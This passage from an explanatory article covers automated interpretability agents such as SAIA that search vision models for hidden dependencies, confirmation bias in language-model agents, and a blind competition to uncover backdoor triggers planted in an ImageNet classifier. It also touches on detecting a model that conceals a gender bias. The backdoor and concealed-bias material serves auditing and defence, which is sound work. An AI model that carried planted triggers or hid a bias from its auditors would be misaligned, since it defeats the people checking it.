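SAIA did worse when the researchers reversed a stereotype, for example with an apron detector that favoured men. They think associations learned by its language model limit the hypotheses it considers. The image generator was biased too, and almost always drew a man when the prompt asked for "a person wearing a tie". SAIA still found that a tie detector depended on the wearer being a man, even when the researchers exaggerated the generator's bias, but it needed more rounds.

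### What SAIA found in CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on CLIP and on YOLOv8, an object detector they tested for use in self-driving cars. They then selected real photographs with and without each attribute and compared the average scores.

| Model and object | Attribute that raises the score | Difference on generated pictures | Difference on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.05 | 0.02 |
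| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| YOLOv8, biker | View from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.21 | 0.42 |

All four effects had the same direction on photographs, which is good evidence that they aren't quirks of the generator. But the generated pictures predicted the sizes of the effects poorly. They overstated both effects for CLIP and understated both for YOLOv8.

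The researchers describe these dependencies as previously unreported. The two CLIP results are hardly surprising, since a teacher or a scientist is difficult to recognise without context. The pedestrian result matters more. In photographs, pedestrians scored 0.49 on average with a crosswalk and 0.07 without one. The paper doesn't give the number of photographs, and people at crosswalks may be closer to the camera, so part of this difference may have another cause. Anyone testing a detector for use in cars could have listed crosswalks, but a cyclist's angle is easier to overlook.

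### How the first guess steers the later ones

In one published search, SAIA first concluded that a teddy bear detector gave higher scores to bears in educational settings. To check this, it compared teddy bears in such settings with teddy bears elsewhere. Pictures of a child interacting with the bear scored highest, so SAIA changed its explanation to child interaction. The detector was presumably the one in the benchmark that depends on young people.

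Testing "educational settings" helped find the right answer, even though the guess was wrong, because children are common in classrooms. Some of the pictures included a child and others didn't, so comparing their scores could show whether a child made a difference.

Suppose the same detector also failed whenever a photograph had a date stamp in the corner. Neither guess would lead SAIA to request a date stamp. If the generator adds one unprompted to 1 picture in 10,000, there is only a 2% chance that any of the 200 pictures in ten full checks will have one. SAIA would probably run fewer than ten checks, because "child interaction" predicts the scores well enough to end the search.

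SAIA's other experiments add more pictures, but far fewer than the millions in the Imagen search. *AnyBottle* (2026), which uses a MAIA-style agent to label visual concepts, gives the agent 25 rounds and recommends one to three prompts or edits per experiment. At one experiment per round, that is up to about 75 pictures.

MAIA often begins with the photographs that score highest. These are useful for finding what raises a score, but they won't include conditions that lower it.

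AdaVision also tends to stay near its first failures, because both its picture searches and GPT-3's suggestions build on them. But the testers in the study were told to leave a group after 8 or 10 failures, and a person can always type something unrelated. An agent could also move on by treating its first explanation as known and searching for whatever that explanation doesn't cover, as StylEx does when it sets aside the pictures that one control accounts for. Li and colleagues propose a branching search that would force SAIA to keep looking for more attributes.

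Language models also tend to choose tests that fit their current guess. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts an experiment in which the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, then let them propose other triples and learn whether those followed it too. The rule was that the numbers increase. Someone who suspects "even numbers that go up by two" and proposes 8, 10, 12 gets a yes, which fits both rules. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would also get a yes, which would show that the guess is wrong.

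With the ordinary instructions, every language model tested proposed more triples that fit its guess than triples that didn't. The six models that reasoned at length before answering found the rule in 42% of games on average, and in 56% when the prompt encouraged them to try opposites or to work out a second rule for the triples that didn't fit. The prompts were less reliable for models that answered directly. One raised their average from 19% to 25%, and the other lowered it to 13%.

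SAIA's ten pictures that should score low play the same role as 1, 2, 3, which may explain much of its advantage over the agent without revision. If some of them score high, SAIA's explanation is incomplete. But the test reveals a second cause only if the pictures happen to show it.

A newer language model might do better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), though not every newer model would. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) measured confirmation bias in agents with a search tool and found effects of more than 40 percentage points for two versions of GPT-5.6, but no clear effect for Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

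Some newer agents also examine a model's internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a model that conceals a gender bias. An agent can check whether the model's internal activity contains information about gender, then alter that activity to see whether the model uses the information. This could expose a bias that doesn't show in the model's answers, but the agent still has to think of testing for gender first.

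### Blind trials

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a blind trial, in which people look for shortcuts that somebody else has planted without knowing what they are. The organisers trained an ImageNet classifier to give certain wrong labels when certain objects appeared in an image, and they kept four of these triggers secret. A spoon could produce the label "lawn mower", a carrot "drum", a chair "coho salmon" and a potted plant "punching bag". The triggers worked only 18% to 40% of the time.

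Five teams submitted guesses. Two named all four triggers, two named three and one named only the spoon, so together they got 15 of 20 right. One wrong guess for "punching bag" was boxing gloves. That team may have found an association the classifier had learned from ordinary photographs, which would be a real discovery in a normal audit.

One of the two winning methods trained an image generator to produce patches that push the classifier towards a chosen answer. The other had a language model write a list of words, then ranked them by how much more sensitive the classifier was to each word than an ordinary ImageNet classifier was. This comparison removes the sensitivities the two classifiers share and leaves the planted trigger. An auditor who suspects that ordinary training has created a shortcut seldom has a classifier without it for comparison, because another classifier trained on similar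 photographs may well have learned the same shortcut.

The teams also knew that there were exactly four triggers to find, all everyday objects. Other kinds of trigger are much harder to find. Four of the twelve triggers that weren't secret were styles, such as a wood grain or elephant skin texture applied to the whole picture. The organisers tested whether pictures or captions from each method helped people pick the right trigger from eight options. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), which introduced this test, the best single method helped people choose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and no method worked for styles. One team in the competition set a new record, but Casper and colleagues conclude that styles are still hard to find.

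The user study by Adebayo and colleagues was closer to an ordinary audit, because some participants didn't know there was anything to find. The researchers showed 200 people predictions from dog-breed classifiers, usually with an explanation, and asked whether they would recommend each classifier for use. The explanations didn't help people who hadn't been warned about planted signals. Even with a warning, only one kind of explanation helped, and only when the signal was easy to see. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, however, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts.
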